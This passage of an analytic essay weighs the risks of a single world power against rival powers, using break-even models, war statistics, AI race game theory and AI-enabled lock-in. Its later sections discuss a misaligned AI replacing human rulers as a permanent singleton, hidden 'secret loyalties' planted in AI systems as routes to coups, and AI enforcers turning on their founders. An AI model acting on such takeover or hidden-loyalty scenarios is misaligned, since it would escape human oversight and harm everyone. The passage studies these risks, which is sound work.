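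The record without a singleton is mixed. Governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer through the Montreal Protocol, and more than seventy years after Hiroshima only nine states had nuclear weapons. More recently, Nielsen notes, biologists who had been working towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise, published a warning and publicly gave up the work. But few people were involved, and they had little to gain from continuing. States mostly went ahead with technologies that promised victory or great wealth, as nuclear weapons did.

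Another objection is that societies deal with problems as they arise. Nielsen calls this the best sceptical reply and grants that it has worked for thousands of innovations. He doubts that it will keep working once superintelligent systems speed up discovery, because institutions may have too little time to adapt. He recalls that in 1945 Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen thinks aligned AI would not remove the problem, because somebody can build a system without safeguards or strip them from an existing one. A dangerous discovery might therefore spread even if no AI ever escaped human control.

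In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković questions Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn. If invention were random, people could only prepare for the worst, but he argues that technologies build on one another and that researchers can map them in advance. A good mechanic does not monitor every part of a car, because he knows which parts tend to fail. With a map of possible technologies, societies could identify the black balls early and avoid inventing them. Ćirković presents this more as an addition to Bostrom's proposals than as a criticism. It does not replace them, because states that knew where to find a decisive weapon would still have a reason to race for it, and a detailed map of dangerous technologies would help people who wanted to use them.

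His other proposal, which concerns the apocalyptic residual, is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism creates a significant fraction of would-be destroyers, so a surveillance state built to stop them could produce more of them. A novel is weak evidence for this. If it is true, the added risk would still be small by Bostrom's calculation, in which doubling the residual raises the risk about as little as halving it lowers it. But the calculation leaves out people inside the regime, who might have access to its weapons and its surveillance system.

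### Lower risk or existential security?

Existential security is a lasting condition in which the yearly risk of existential catastrophe is close to zero. Anything short of it only postpones catastrophe. The philosopher Bertrand Russell told the House of Lords in 1945 that it was "not enough to make war rare" (quoted in the EA Forum's entry *vulnerable world hypothesis*). He was right if the yearly risk stays constant, because even a rare catastrophe would then almost certainly happen eventually.

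With the earlier figures (h at 0.1 per cent a year, d at 0.01 per cent and a worthless bad singleton), a perfectly secure singleton needs only a 9 per cent chance of being good to break even. If it removes only half the hazard, the remaining hazard k is 0.05 per cent, and the break-even p rises to (0.01 + 0.05)/(0.01 + 0.1), or about 55 per cent. Removing nine tenths of the hazard lowers the break-even p to 18 per cent, and removing 99 per cent lowers it to 10. The case for a singleton that would only make the world much safer is therefore far weaker than the case for one that would make it secure.

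Bostrom's argument does not establish that a singleton would make the future safe. He says that policing and global governance would stabilise *most* vulnerabilities. Type-0 accidents would remain, since by definition coordinated parties would cause them too, and he adds in a note that rulers with powerful surveillance might be more or less prone to such mistakes. A singleton could avoid new experiments altogether, but Bostrom himself gives a stable global regime that blocks further technological change as an example of what could lead to permanent stagnation. A singleton would have to take enough care to survive while still taking the risks needed to keep developing for thousands of years.

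The hypothesis also makes the multipolar side of the comparison sound clearer than it is. By "devastation" Bostrom means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. That death toll would be more than double the combined share killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu, but humanity could recover from it. A world might therefore be vulnerable in his sense and still have a low hazard rate, because h counts only permanent losses. He chose the lower threshold because people who distrust surveillance might still accept surveillance that prevents the destruction of whole regions. Weighing that benefit against a possibly permanent tyranny requires the stronger version of the hypothesis, in which the technology causes an existential catastrophe. Bostrom defines that version but mostly argues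 with the weaker one.

Even the stronger version may be false, so it does not settle the question. If there is a chance q that some technology will soon destroy a multipolar world, and that world is otherwise as safe as a singleton, then the break-even p, the probability that the singleton is good, is roughly 1 − q. Somebody who gives such a technology a 10 per cent chance should prefer a singleton only if it is at least about 90 per cent likely to be good.

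Thorstad shows why removing one danger achieves little when others remain. An earlier study had found that a 250-billion-dollar programme to cut biological risk by 1 per cent would cost between 18 and 50 dollars per extra year of human life, on one of its estimates of that risk. The study ignored all other existential risks. When Thorstad assumes a total risk of 20 per cent a century, the cost rises to between 7,100 and 20,000 dollars, because humanity, if saved from a pandemic, is likely to die out soon for some other reason. The same reasoning applies to a regime that controls only one weapon.

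It also means that each further reduction is worth more than the last. Halving a constant risk of 20 per cent a century adds five centuries to the expected future, halving it again adds ten, and cutting it from 5 to 1 per cent adds eighty. This supports Bostrom's preference for a general remedy over a series of partial ones, but it also makes the final reductions the most valuable, and those are where a singleton's own accidents and failures matter most.

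### The dispute over a time of perils

As the break-even model showed, a singleton that lasted only a century would gain very little. If the risk is constant, the singleton would add exactly one century to the expected future, whether the risk is 2 per cent a century or 20. High risk makes protection look urgent, but it also means there is less future to protect. Future Matters, a newsletter on longtermism (the view that protecting the long-run future is a moral priority), describes this as a tension between the popular claims that existential risk is high and that humanity's future is vast. Thorstad pointed out this tension in a separate paper.

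The tension goes away if the present danger is temporary, a claim Thorstad calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis. Its best-known defender, the philosopher Toby Ord, answered the objection in *The Precipice* (2020), before Thorstad's papers appeared. Ord puts existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. He thinks that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, that this level of risk cannot last, and that people can still lower it and keep it low. Future Matters reports that Carl Shulman and most other prominent writers on existential risk also expect the risk to fall to near zero if humanity survives the next few centuries.

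The benefit depends on how low the risk falls. If the risk is one in six this century and 1 per cent in each later century, the expected future is about 83 centuries. If the later risk is 0.01 per cent per century, the expected future is about 8,300 centuries. Even a world much safer than today's would lose almost all of the future that Ord and Bostrom hope for.

The evidence that the danger is new is fairly good. Humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years but, as Bostrom notes, has no such record with the dangers it creates. That the danger is new does not mean it will end soon, however. Under the vulnerable world hypothesis, a period of vulnerability closes when protection becomes affordable. If no protection is possible, which Bostrom thinks may be true of nuclear weapons, the world stays vulnerable permanently unless it changes how it governs itself. Further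 inventions may also create new vulnerabilities while old ones are closing.

Even if Ord is right, Bostrom may not be, because a singleton might not be the only way out of the time of perils. Rival powers might also get through it by developing defences or agreeing on a few strict rules. Suppose that they face a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, and that it disappears after 300 years even without a singleton. The break-even p is then about 74 per cent, which is also about the rivals' chance of surviving the dangerous period. If the danger lasts 1,000 years, the break-even p is about 39 per cent and the rivals' chance of survival is 37 per cent. So if the danger will pass by itself, a perfectly secure singleton is worth the gamble only if it is at least about as likely to be good as the rivals are to survive until then.

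## How dangerous a multipolar world is, year after year

The rivals' chance of survival depends on the hazard rate h, and the 0.1 per cent a year in the earlier calculations was only an illustration. Nobody has measured the true rate, because humanity has never suffered a catastrophe it could not recover from. Researchers have to estimate it from smaller disasters, near misses, expert opinion and models of how rivals behave.

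### Which catastrophes count

The world recovered from the Second World War within decades. A worse war might do permanent damage, for example by leaving a tyranny that nobody could remove, and the worst would kill everyone. Only permanent damage and extinction count towards h, while a recoverable disaster lowers v_M instead.

Recoverable wars change the comparison little. If a war as deadly as the Second World War came every 161 years, and each one destroyed as much value as ten good years provide, the average year would be worth about 6 per cent less, and the break-even p would fall from 9.1 to 8.5 per cent. Tens of millions of deaths are a small correction here only because they are weighed against a future of ten thousand years.

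### Two centuries of war

The figure of 161 years comes from the statistics of war. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested two claims the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson made in the 1940s. Richardson thought that wars begin at random, at a constant average rate, and that their sizes follow a power law, so very large wars are rare but much less rare than most people would guess. Both claims fit the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. Among wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, one ten times as deadly was only about 3.4 times as rare. With such a distribution, the average size of a war is not stable, because a single enormous war can outweigh all the others.

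The relative calm since 1940 would have to last about another hundred years to be convincing evidence that the world has become safer. Clauset counted 19 wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths, the deadliest quarter of the wars he studied, between 1823 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003. He then simulated many alternative histories, keeping the real starting dates and giving each war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes. About 62 per cent of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940, although a new war was equally likely to be large at any date. If the risk is constant, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43 per cent per century, or about one such war every 161 years.

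The test could easily miss a moderate improvement because there have been so few large wars, and Clauset claims only to rule out a dramatic one. He also counts deaths in absolute numbers, because he sees little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. The share of humanity that dies probably matters more for recovery. The 16.6 million battle deaths of the Second World War were about 0.7 per cent of the world's population in 1940 but would be about 0.2 per cent today. However, battle deaths leave out civilians, who would be most of the victims of a nuclear war. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, cites work by Cirillo and Taleb, which similarly concludes that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically.

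Large wars mostly become large by escalating, and seldom by starting large or lasting unusually long, according to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025), which studied yearly battle deaths in conflicts from 1946 to 2008. Each further year of fighting carries about a 10 per cent risk that the yearly death toll will roughly double, and a 1 per cent risk that it will grow tenfold or more. Very deadly civil wars tend to become less deadly, but wars between states showed no such tendency, though the evidence on them is thin, with only 97 year-to-year changes from 18 conflicts. To reproduce the sizes of wars between states, Clauset and colleagues had to use the escalation pattern of civil wars, make the first year twenty times as deadly and double the speed of escalation.

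To get h from these numbers, we also need the chance that a war as large as the Second World War would do permanent damage. The table shows how much depends on that chance. It assumes that war is the only hazard, a singleton would be perfectly secure, a bad singleton is worthless and the discount rate is 0.01 per cent, as before.

| Chance that such a war is unrecoverable | Hazard from war, per year | Break-even p |
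|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.006% | 62% |
| 10% | 0.06% | 14% |
| 50% | 0.3% | 3% |

We cannot estimate the chance of a war that civilisation does not recover from using past wars, because it has recovered from all of them. Extending Richardson's curve far beyond the data does not help either, because it implies that about once every 4,000 years a war would cause more battle deaths than there are people alive. Such a war is impossible, so the curve must bend somewhere, and nobody knows where.

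### Near misses and expert estimates

Two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and no nuclear war has followed. That record is limited evidence that the risk is low, because at the usual 95 per cent confidence level it rules out only a constant risk above about 3.9 per cent a year. If the risk had been 1 per cent a year, the world would still have had a 46 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war for all 77 years.

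Near misses seem to offer more information, but using them requires judging how close each one came to nuclear war. According to Rendall and colleagues, the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Suppose historians agreed on a list of ten such episodes. If each had a 1 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, the average risk would be about 0.13 per cent a year, and if each had a 10 per cent chance, it would be 1.3 per cent. The list alone can't show which is right. These are also risks of nuclear war, not of permanent loss, and converting one into the other requires the chance that a nuclear war would cause permanent loss, which is unknown. Rendall and colleagues call it a statistical near-certainty that deterrence will fail in the long run. That is true of any risk that never falls towards zero, but it leaves open whether the long run means a century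 or a hundred thousand years.

Most of the recent expert estimates concern AI, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) collect several in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Median forecasts of the chance of human extinction from the arrival of superintelligence are often around 5 per cent. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 per cent. From these figures, Roussel and colleagues settle on a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if states race, but they warn that the surveys are subject to significant uncertainty.

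None of these figures is a yearly rate or specific to a multipolar world. The same accident could happen to a state that was trying to found a singleton, so we shouldn't attribute the whole 15 per cent to rivalry. Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six risk from all causes over the next hundred years comes to about 0.18 per cent a year if spread evenly, but a large part of it is AI risk too. Experts on machine learning also have no obvious advantage in predicting wars or judging whether civilisation would recover from one.

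A defensible estimate of h therefore has to span at least a factor of a hundred. Suppose someone thinks hazards of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 per cent a year are equally likely. The model requires averaging the worth of the three possible futures, which gives a break-even p of 50 per cent. Using the average hazard of 0.037 per cent would give only 21 per cent. Uncertainty about the hazard is thus a reason for caution about the gamble.

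### Why rivals cut corners

The war data describe a world without superintelligent machines. To judge the danger from rivals who compete to build one, researchers have to rely mostly on game theory. The best-known model is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. It works as follows:

1. There are n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ.
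2. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins.
3. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.
4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

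The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se, so it gains εse/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster is now higher by ε, so it loses ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

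According to the formula, the race is safer with fewer teams, less enmity, or a technology in which skill matters more than recklessness (a larger μ). Information has a less obvious effect. The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 2 and maximum enmity, calculated from the model's formulas.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
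| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about capabilities. But when enmity between teams is low and capability matters little relative to risk-taking in deciding who wins, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own.

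In the model, adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capabilities. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. With enmity at one half and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3.0 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. So the model does not support the claim that having fewer powers is always safer.

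The model does support the claim that rivalry itself creates risk, because a single team would have no rivals and would choose complete safety. This assumes that a team taking every precaution never fails. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a careful monopoly could fail too. The model also gives the risk per race, not per year, so estimating h also requires an assumption about how often races happen. Roussel and colleagues note that a state which loses the race might still build its own system afterwards. Four independent attempts, each with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, would together carry a 48 per cent chance.

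### When a state would rather pause

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams with maximum enmity regard a disaster as no worse than a rival's victory. The model by Roussel and colleagues allows a disaster to be much worse, even for a state that would lose everything to a victorious rival. Two states each choose either to race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if they win, or to pause for complete safety. A safe victory is worth 1, and an uncontrolled superintelligence gives both states a payoff of −C, where C can be greater than 1. The model also includes the leader's head start, the size of the winner's advantage (W, from 0 to 1), and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

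The possible cases fall into four "worlds", depending on the equilibrium. In Safe Harmony, C is so high that each state pauses whatever the other does. In Preemption, C is low and both race. In Trust, each state will pause if it expects the other to, and race if it doesn't. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because the leader's pause gives the laggard a chance to catch up.

The formulas in the paper's appendix give the boundaries. If the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale), they race when C, the cost of catastrophe, is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in the world of Trust, and only above 8.9 will each pause regardless. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that doubts the prize exists has less reason to gamble for it. If uncertainty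 stays low but the winner gains less (W = 0.7), the boundaries are about 0.8 and 5.9. A head start of 0.3 produces Subversion, in which the leader pauses at any value of C but the laggard races until C reaches about 3.9, so most of the danger comes from the weaker state.

Rivalry therefore need not end in a race, even between selfish states, if both fear a loss of control enough. Roussel and colleagues believe this fear is growing, and cite open letters, polls and the AI safety institutes that governments began setting up in 2023. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. The Trump administration has announced that it wants global AI dominance and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. The model has also not been peer reviewed and is very simple. In it, two players each choose once, and a pause removes the risk entirely.

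### The bid for supremacy as a danger in itself

Neither model includes armies, but rivals who fear losing a race to superintelligence can attack as well as cut corners. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from what people who want the United States to race usually assume, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and understand this. If both assumptions are true, they argue, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might then attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, hoping that a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike would not lead to all-out war.

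Katzke and Futerman think a state could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if the rivals expected to win themselves. If rivals did not understand the stakes, there would be no reason to race. Secrecy is unlikely, because the project would need enormous data centres and energy supplies. Rivals who expected to win would have to be so close behind that nobody could spare time for safety. If rivals can steal the technology through espionage, the leader loses its lead, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

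This weakens one of the main arguments for racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, hopes that the United States can gain a healthy lead and use part of it to improve safety. The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner's level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, so a large enough lead allows complete safety. But a lead that everyone can see would also give a rival reason to strike first, so a state could have trouble being safe from both accidents and attack.

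Rendall and colleagues find reasons to doubt that a state would go to war to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might not destroy the programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. But states that feared a rival's decisive advantage have started preventive wars before. Visible signs of an intelligence explosion would make that fear more concrete, and much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where a crisis is already possible. Katzke and Futerman mention a war game in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict. The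 game shows that players find such a move plausible, but it doesn't show that governments would make it.

In the break-even model, this danger is part of q, the chance that an attempt to create a singleton ends in disaster. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the attempt sets off an unrecoverable war and, if it does not, a 15 per cent chance that the project destroys humanity by accident. The attempt then avoids both disasters with probability 0.9 × 0.85, or about 77 per cent, and the break-even p rises from 9 to 12 per cent if a bad singleton has no value. An accident that left a misaligned machine in charge would count as a bad singleton instead, and including it in q as well would make the attempt look worse than it is.

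The danger that a bid for supremacy ends in disaster also counts against the multipolar world, because any power in it can make a bid. If someone tries in 1 per cent of years, and each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of ending in an unrecoverable disaster, bids alone add 0.1 percentage points to the annual hazard h, as much as the entire hazard in the original illustration. A state that refuses to seek supremacy does not stop others from trying, and Katzke and Futerman show how that can trap a rational state. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back, and it considers Chinese supremacy as bad as a loss of control. It will go ahead because that seems the smaller risk, although its project endangers all of humanity.

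Katzke and Futerman nevertheless believe that states can escape the race, because each would rather hold back if the other did. In their example, both get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival nothing. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that the other will. The payoffs are illustrative, though, and the argument depends on a lone racer doing worse than it would if both held back. A state confident that it could win without a war or an accident might prefer to race even if its rival held back.

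### Does the danger fall or rise?

The break-even model showed that gambling on a singleton is far harder to justify if the hazard halves every century than if it stays constant. The war record gives little support for such a decline. Between 1823 and 2003 the number of states, their trade and their weapons all changed greatly, yet the frequency and size of wars stayed consistent with a constant process. Clauset calls this a profound mystery and suggests that growing peace among the European powers may have coincided with more wars elsewhere. He also warns that forces that promote peace can reverse, and that deeper economic ties may provoke a nationalist reaction.

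Even if wars remain as frequent as before, the worst possible war has become much worse. Several states can now endanger civilisation, which none could do in the nineteenth century. A larger share of large wars would therefore probably be unrecoverable, and that share would rise further if the means of mass destruction became cheap, as Bostrom fears. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A 2020 survey found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. In most versions of the racing model, more competitors increase the danger.

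AI could also make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that it shortens the time for decisions in a crisis and may tempt weaker nuclear states to automate their launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Nobody can measure an AI system's military value as precisely as they can count missiles, so two states could both go to war expecting to win. But they also think AI could make governments better informed and less likely to misjudge each other.

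Rivals sometimes learn from each other. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues argue that the same interest gives every state a reason to share solutions to the alignment problem, since none gains from a rival losing control of its AI. This kind of learning could steadily reduce the risk of accidents. It does less to prevent deliberate war, and states can draw the wrong lesson from a long run of good luck. Rendall and colleagues think that decades without nuclear war have led states to behave as if deterrence will always succeed.

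## Whether a bad singleton would really last for ever

Rival powers face danger for as long as they coexist, and the fear about a singleton is that a bad one would never end. In the earlier model, the break-even p was much lower for a bad singleton with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of collapsing back into a multipolar world than for one that lasted for ever. The table extends that calculation to other lifetimes, with h still at 0.1 per cent a year and d at 0.01 per cent.

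| Average life of a bad singleton | Break-even p if each bad year cancels one good year | Break-even p if each bad year cancels ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 years | 10% | 50% |
| 10,000 years | 38% | 85% |
| 100,000 years | 52% | 91% |
| For ever | 55% | 92% |

A tyranny that lasts 100,000 years on average is nearly as bad a prospect as an eternal one, so it hardly matters whether a bad singleton would literally last for ever. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, most forms of long-lasting totalitarianism would not be perpetual. That is reassuring if they would last a few centuries, but much less so if they would last tens of thousands of years.

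### How tyrannies have ended

No tyranny has come close to lasting ten thousand years. The table lists the usual reasons tyrannies end and what a regime would need to escape each one.

| What ended or softened the regime | Example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler's death | After Stalin died in 1953, his successors released most of the prisoners in the labour camps | Rulers who do not die |
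| A successor with other aims | Mikhail Gorbachev loosened Soviet controls after 1985 | Successors built or screened for loyalty |
| Defeat from outside | The Allies destroyed Nazi Germany in 1945, and Vietnam drove out the Khmer Rouge in 1979 | No outside powers |
| Foreign example | East Germans could watch West German television | No freer country to compare with |
| Revolt | The Romanian army changed sides in 1989 | Soldiers and police who are machines |

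Any singleton removes outside defeat and foreign example, with or without AI. AI could remove the other three.

The economist Bryan Caplan connected these causes in a 2005 post on the economics website Econlib. He thinks succession is the key to how long a totalitarian regime lasts, since the founders may be fanatics but their heirs often are not. A regime could keep its heirs loyal by shutting them off from the world, but then it would fall dangerously behind its rivals. If it lets them see how people live elsewhere, they lose faith in the system. This dilemma exists only while freer countries exist. Caplan therefore sees danger in any technology that helps solve the succession problem and in any political movement towards world government.

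In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) gave a 5 per cent probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. When he quoted the estimate on Econlib (2008), he added that people who turn to world government to handle global risks could easily be preparing the way for this greater risk. He admits that the number involves guesswork. It is also easy to misuse, because it already allows for the chance that no world government ever forms. If that chance were three in four, a world government that did form would have a one in five chance of becoming a long-lasting tyranny.

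Caplan's worry applies directly to Bostrom's proposals. According to 80,000 Hours, Caplan sees fascism and communism as movements built on the idea that only great sacrifices can save the world from a grave danger. A surveillance state could justify itself in the same way by pointing to climate change or engineered pandemics, and these dangers would be real, unlike many that past dictators invoked.

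### A constitution with a machine to enforce it

Caplan's chapter is mainly about human rulers. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in*, explain how artificial general intelligence could make an institution last far longer than its founders. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill, restates their argument. It begins with a hegemon, which might be a country, a company, an alliance or a world government, that has no military equal and wants to keep some constitution in force indefinitely. It could proceed as follows:

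1. The hegemon trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal. The constitution can be very complex.
2. It gives this AGI the means of enforcement. The AGI might run the country itself. Alternatively, every military and police robot might obey the constitution, refer unclear cases to the AGI, and watch for anyone building machines that would not obey.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in many places.
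4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the stored original to check that they still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the American constitution means, instead of having to ask the Supreme Court as people do now.

Copying largely solves the problem of physical loss if the losses are independent. Suppose that the regime keeps copies at ten sites, each with a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in a given year, and replaces lost copies at the end of each year. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is then 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If one event could destroy every site at once, the risk is roughly the probability of that event, however many copies there are. Copying also doesn't protect against a mistake in the original, because every copy contains it.

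Checking each generation against the original deals with gradual change. When each generation trains only the next, small departures can add up, as they do in a photocopy of a photocopy. If the original examines every generation, no departure can grow beyond what it would notice. But the original knows only the world in which the hegemon trained it. It would need a long briefing before ruling on a new question, such as whether a copied human mind may vote, and whoever wrote the briefing would have some influence over the answer. A founder could let the original learn about the new world first, but then it would no longer be quite the original.

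The second step matters most because it removes the need for human cooperation. Dictators have always depended on many people to carry out their orders, and revolts have often succeeded once soldiers refused to shoot. Robots that enforce a constitution would not refuse unless somebody had designed them to.

MacAskill adds ways to make the rulers and subjects permanent too. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind into a computer, he could have lived indefinitely and staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A regime could also choose the preferences of the beings it creates, most of whom would probably be AIs. MacAskill therefore thinks fictional dystopias, in which people secretly hate their rulers, are misleading. He thinks a future dictatorship would more likely design its subjects to approve of it, so it would have no reason to spy on them.

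### From ten years to ten thousand

A new regime would not have all of this at once, but MacAskill argues that it would not need to. A world government that could be fairly sure of staying in power for ten years might use those years to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone can build a permanent institution. He thinks the American Founding Fathers may have reached escape velocity, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds its liberal ideas into the institutions that AGI enforces.

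Whether a regime can last for ever depends on how quickly its risk of collapse falls. Suppose that two regimes look the same in their first ten years, each with a 10 per cent chance of collapse, and that each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before. If the first regime's chance of collapse stays at 10 per cent per stage, it has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, or roughly ten thousand years, and it will eventually fall. If the second regime's chance of collapse halves at every stage, it has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

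If the risk of collapse falls over time, an average lifetime can also mislead. If a bad singleton had an even chance of collapsing within its first few decades and otherwise lasted for ever, the break-even p would be about 38 per cent when each bad year cancels one good year. The figure is the same for a singleton with an average life of 10,000 years, even though half of the regimes in the first case would be gone within a human lifetime. Resistance therefore matters most in the early decades. 80,000 Hours expects a regime trying to lock itself in to meet serious technical obstacles, as well as opposition from its citizens and the rest of the world. The last of these would not apply to a regime that was already a singleton, because it would have no outside powers to oppose it.

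### What might still bring it down

The most obvious objection is that politics has always been in flux. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. The comparison only illustrates his view. His evidence is that AGI or one power's supremacy might remove the main sources of change so far, such as death, new generations, inventions and foreign rivals. Holden Karnofsky, who popularised the idea that this century could lock in the distant future, conceded in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. He relied partly on informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Riedel later co-wrote, describes a mechanism in much more detail, but nobody has tested any part of it over even one human lifetime.

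A regime's AI enforcers obey some person or text, and its leaders can split over which. Leaders who shared control of an AGI could fall out as the heirs of past dictators did. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on LessWrong, lists secret loyalties among the routes to an AI-enabled coup, meaning hidden objectives that make an AI favour a particular person or group. An engineer inside the regime could also plant these, so a human regime might suffer repeated palace coups. But the winner of each coup would inherit the robots and the surveillance system, so the singleton would survive under a new ruler.

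A misaligned AI is less vulnerable to splits. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, argues that the parts of one AI share its interests and so will never betray it. That holds if the copies all want the same state of the world, but not if each copy wants something for itself, such as its own survival or reward, because the copies are then rivals.

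*Drift in values.* A human ruler who lives for ever may still change his values. MacAskill grants that a world dictator might give up power or reflect deeply on his values, but he thinks either is unlikely, because a dictator need never hear an opposing argument and people who seize such power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) adds that a dictator might avoid learning what is morally valuable so that his preferences stay the same. With enough control over his own brain or code, he could make them permanent.

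Drift in a misaligned AI's goals is harder to predict, since nobody would have chosen those goals or know how stable they were. The AI would usually have a reason to prevent drift, because a later version with other goals would not pursue its present ones. If it wanted to build a more capable successor, it would face its own version of the alignment problem. But a singleton has no competitors, so it could wait until it had solved that problem or never build one.

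*Errors in the goals.* The scheme in *AGI and Lock-in* requires the founders to align the enforcer correctly, which nobody yet knows how to do for a superintelligent system. But an error would not necessarily end the regime. It could produce an AGI that faithfully enforces something the founders did not mean, and step 4 would protect the mistake. In the worst case, the enforcer would turn on its founders and replace a human tyranny with rule by a misaligned AI. Errors of this kind are a better reason to doubt that a good singleton would stay good than to expect a bad one to fall. They do not affect a misaligned AI in the same way, because it can copy itself instead of writing its goals down.

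MacAskill expects unplanned shocks to become rarer, because better forecasting would prevent many of them and a civilisation that had made every discovery worth making would have no new inventions to upset it. But this "technological maturity" is hypothetical, and a regime would have to survive until it was reached. MacAskill expects an AI-driven explosion of technology to compress that period into years or decades, which would be a time of enormous upheaval for any government. The argument that unplanned shocks could end a regime applies about equally to human and machine rulers. However, a shock large enough to destroy a regime with copies in many places might also kill most of its subjects.

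Immanuel Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), preferred separate states, despite their wars, to a universal monarchy in which one power had absorbed the rest. He argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, and that a soulless despotism destroys the seeds of good and then falls into anarchy. Large empires have often followed this pattern. The Mongol empire, for example, split into rival khanates within about half a century of Genghis Khan's death.

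Kant's argument assumes that distant human officials pursue their own interests and that reports and orders travel slowly. Wu describes the same problems in large companies, where selfish behaviour is harder to spot and every layer of management adds delay. Officials who were copies of one AI would read the law identically everywhere, and a signal can reach the far side of the Earth in less than a tenth of a second. On one planet, then, Kant's prediction seems weak for a misaligned AI and only somewhat stronger for human rulers, who could still quarrel among themselves at the centre. It regains some force for a government spread over several stars, because a message from Earth takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star beyond the Sun.

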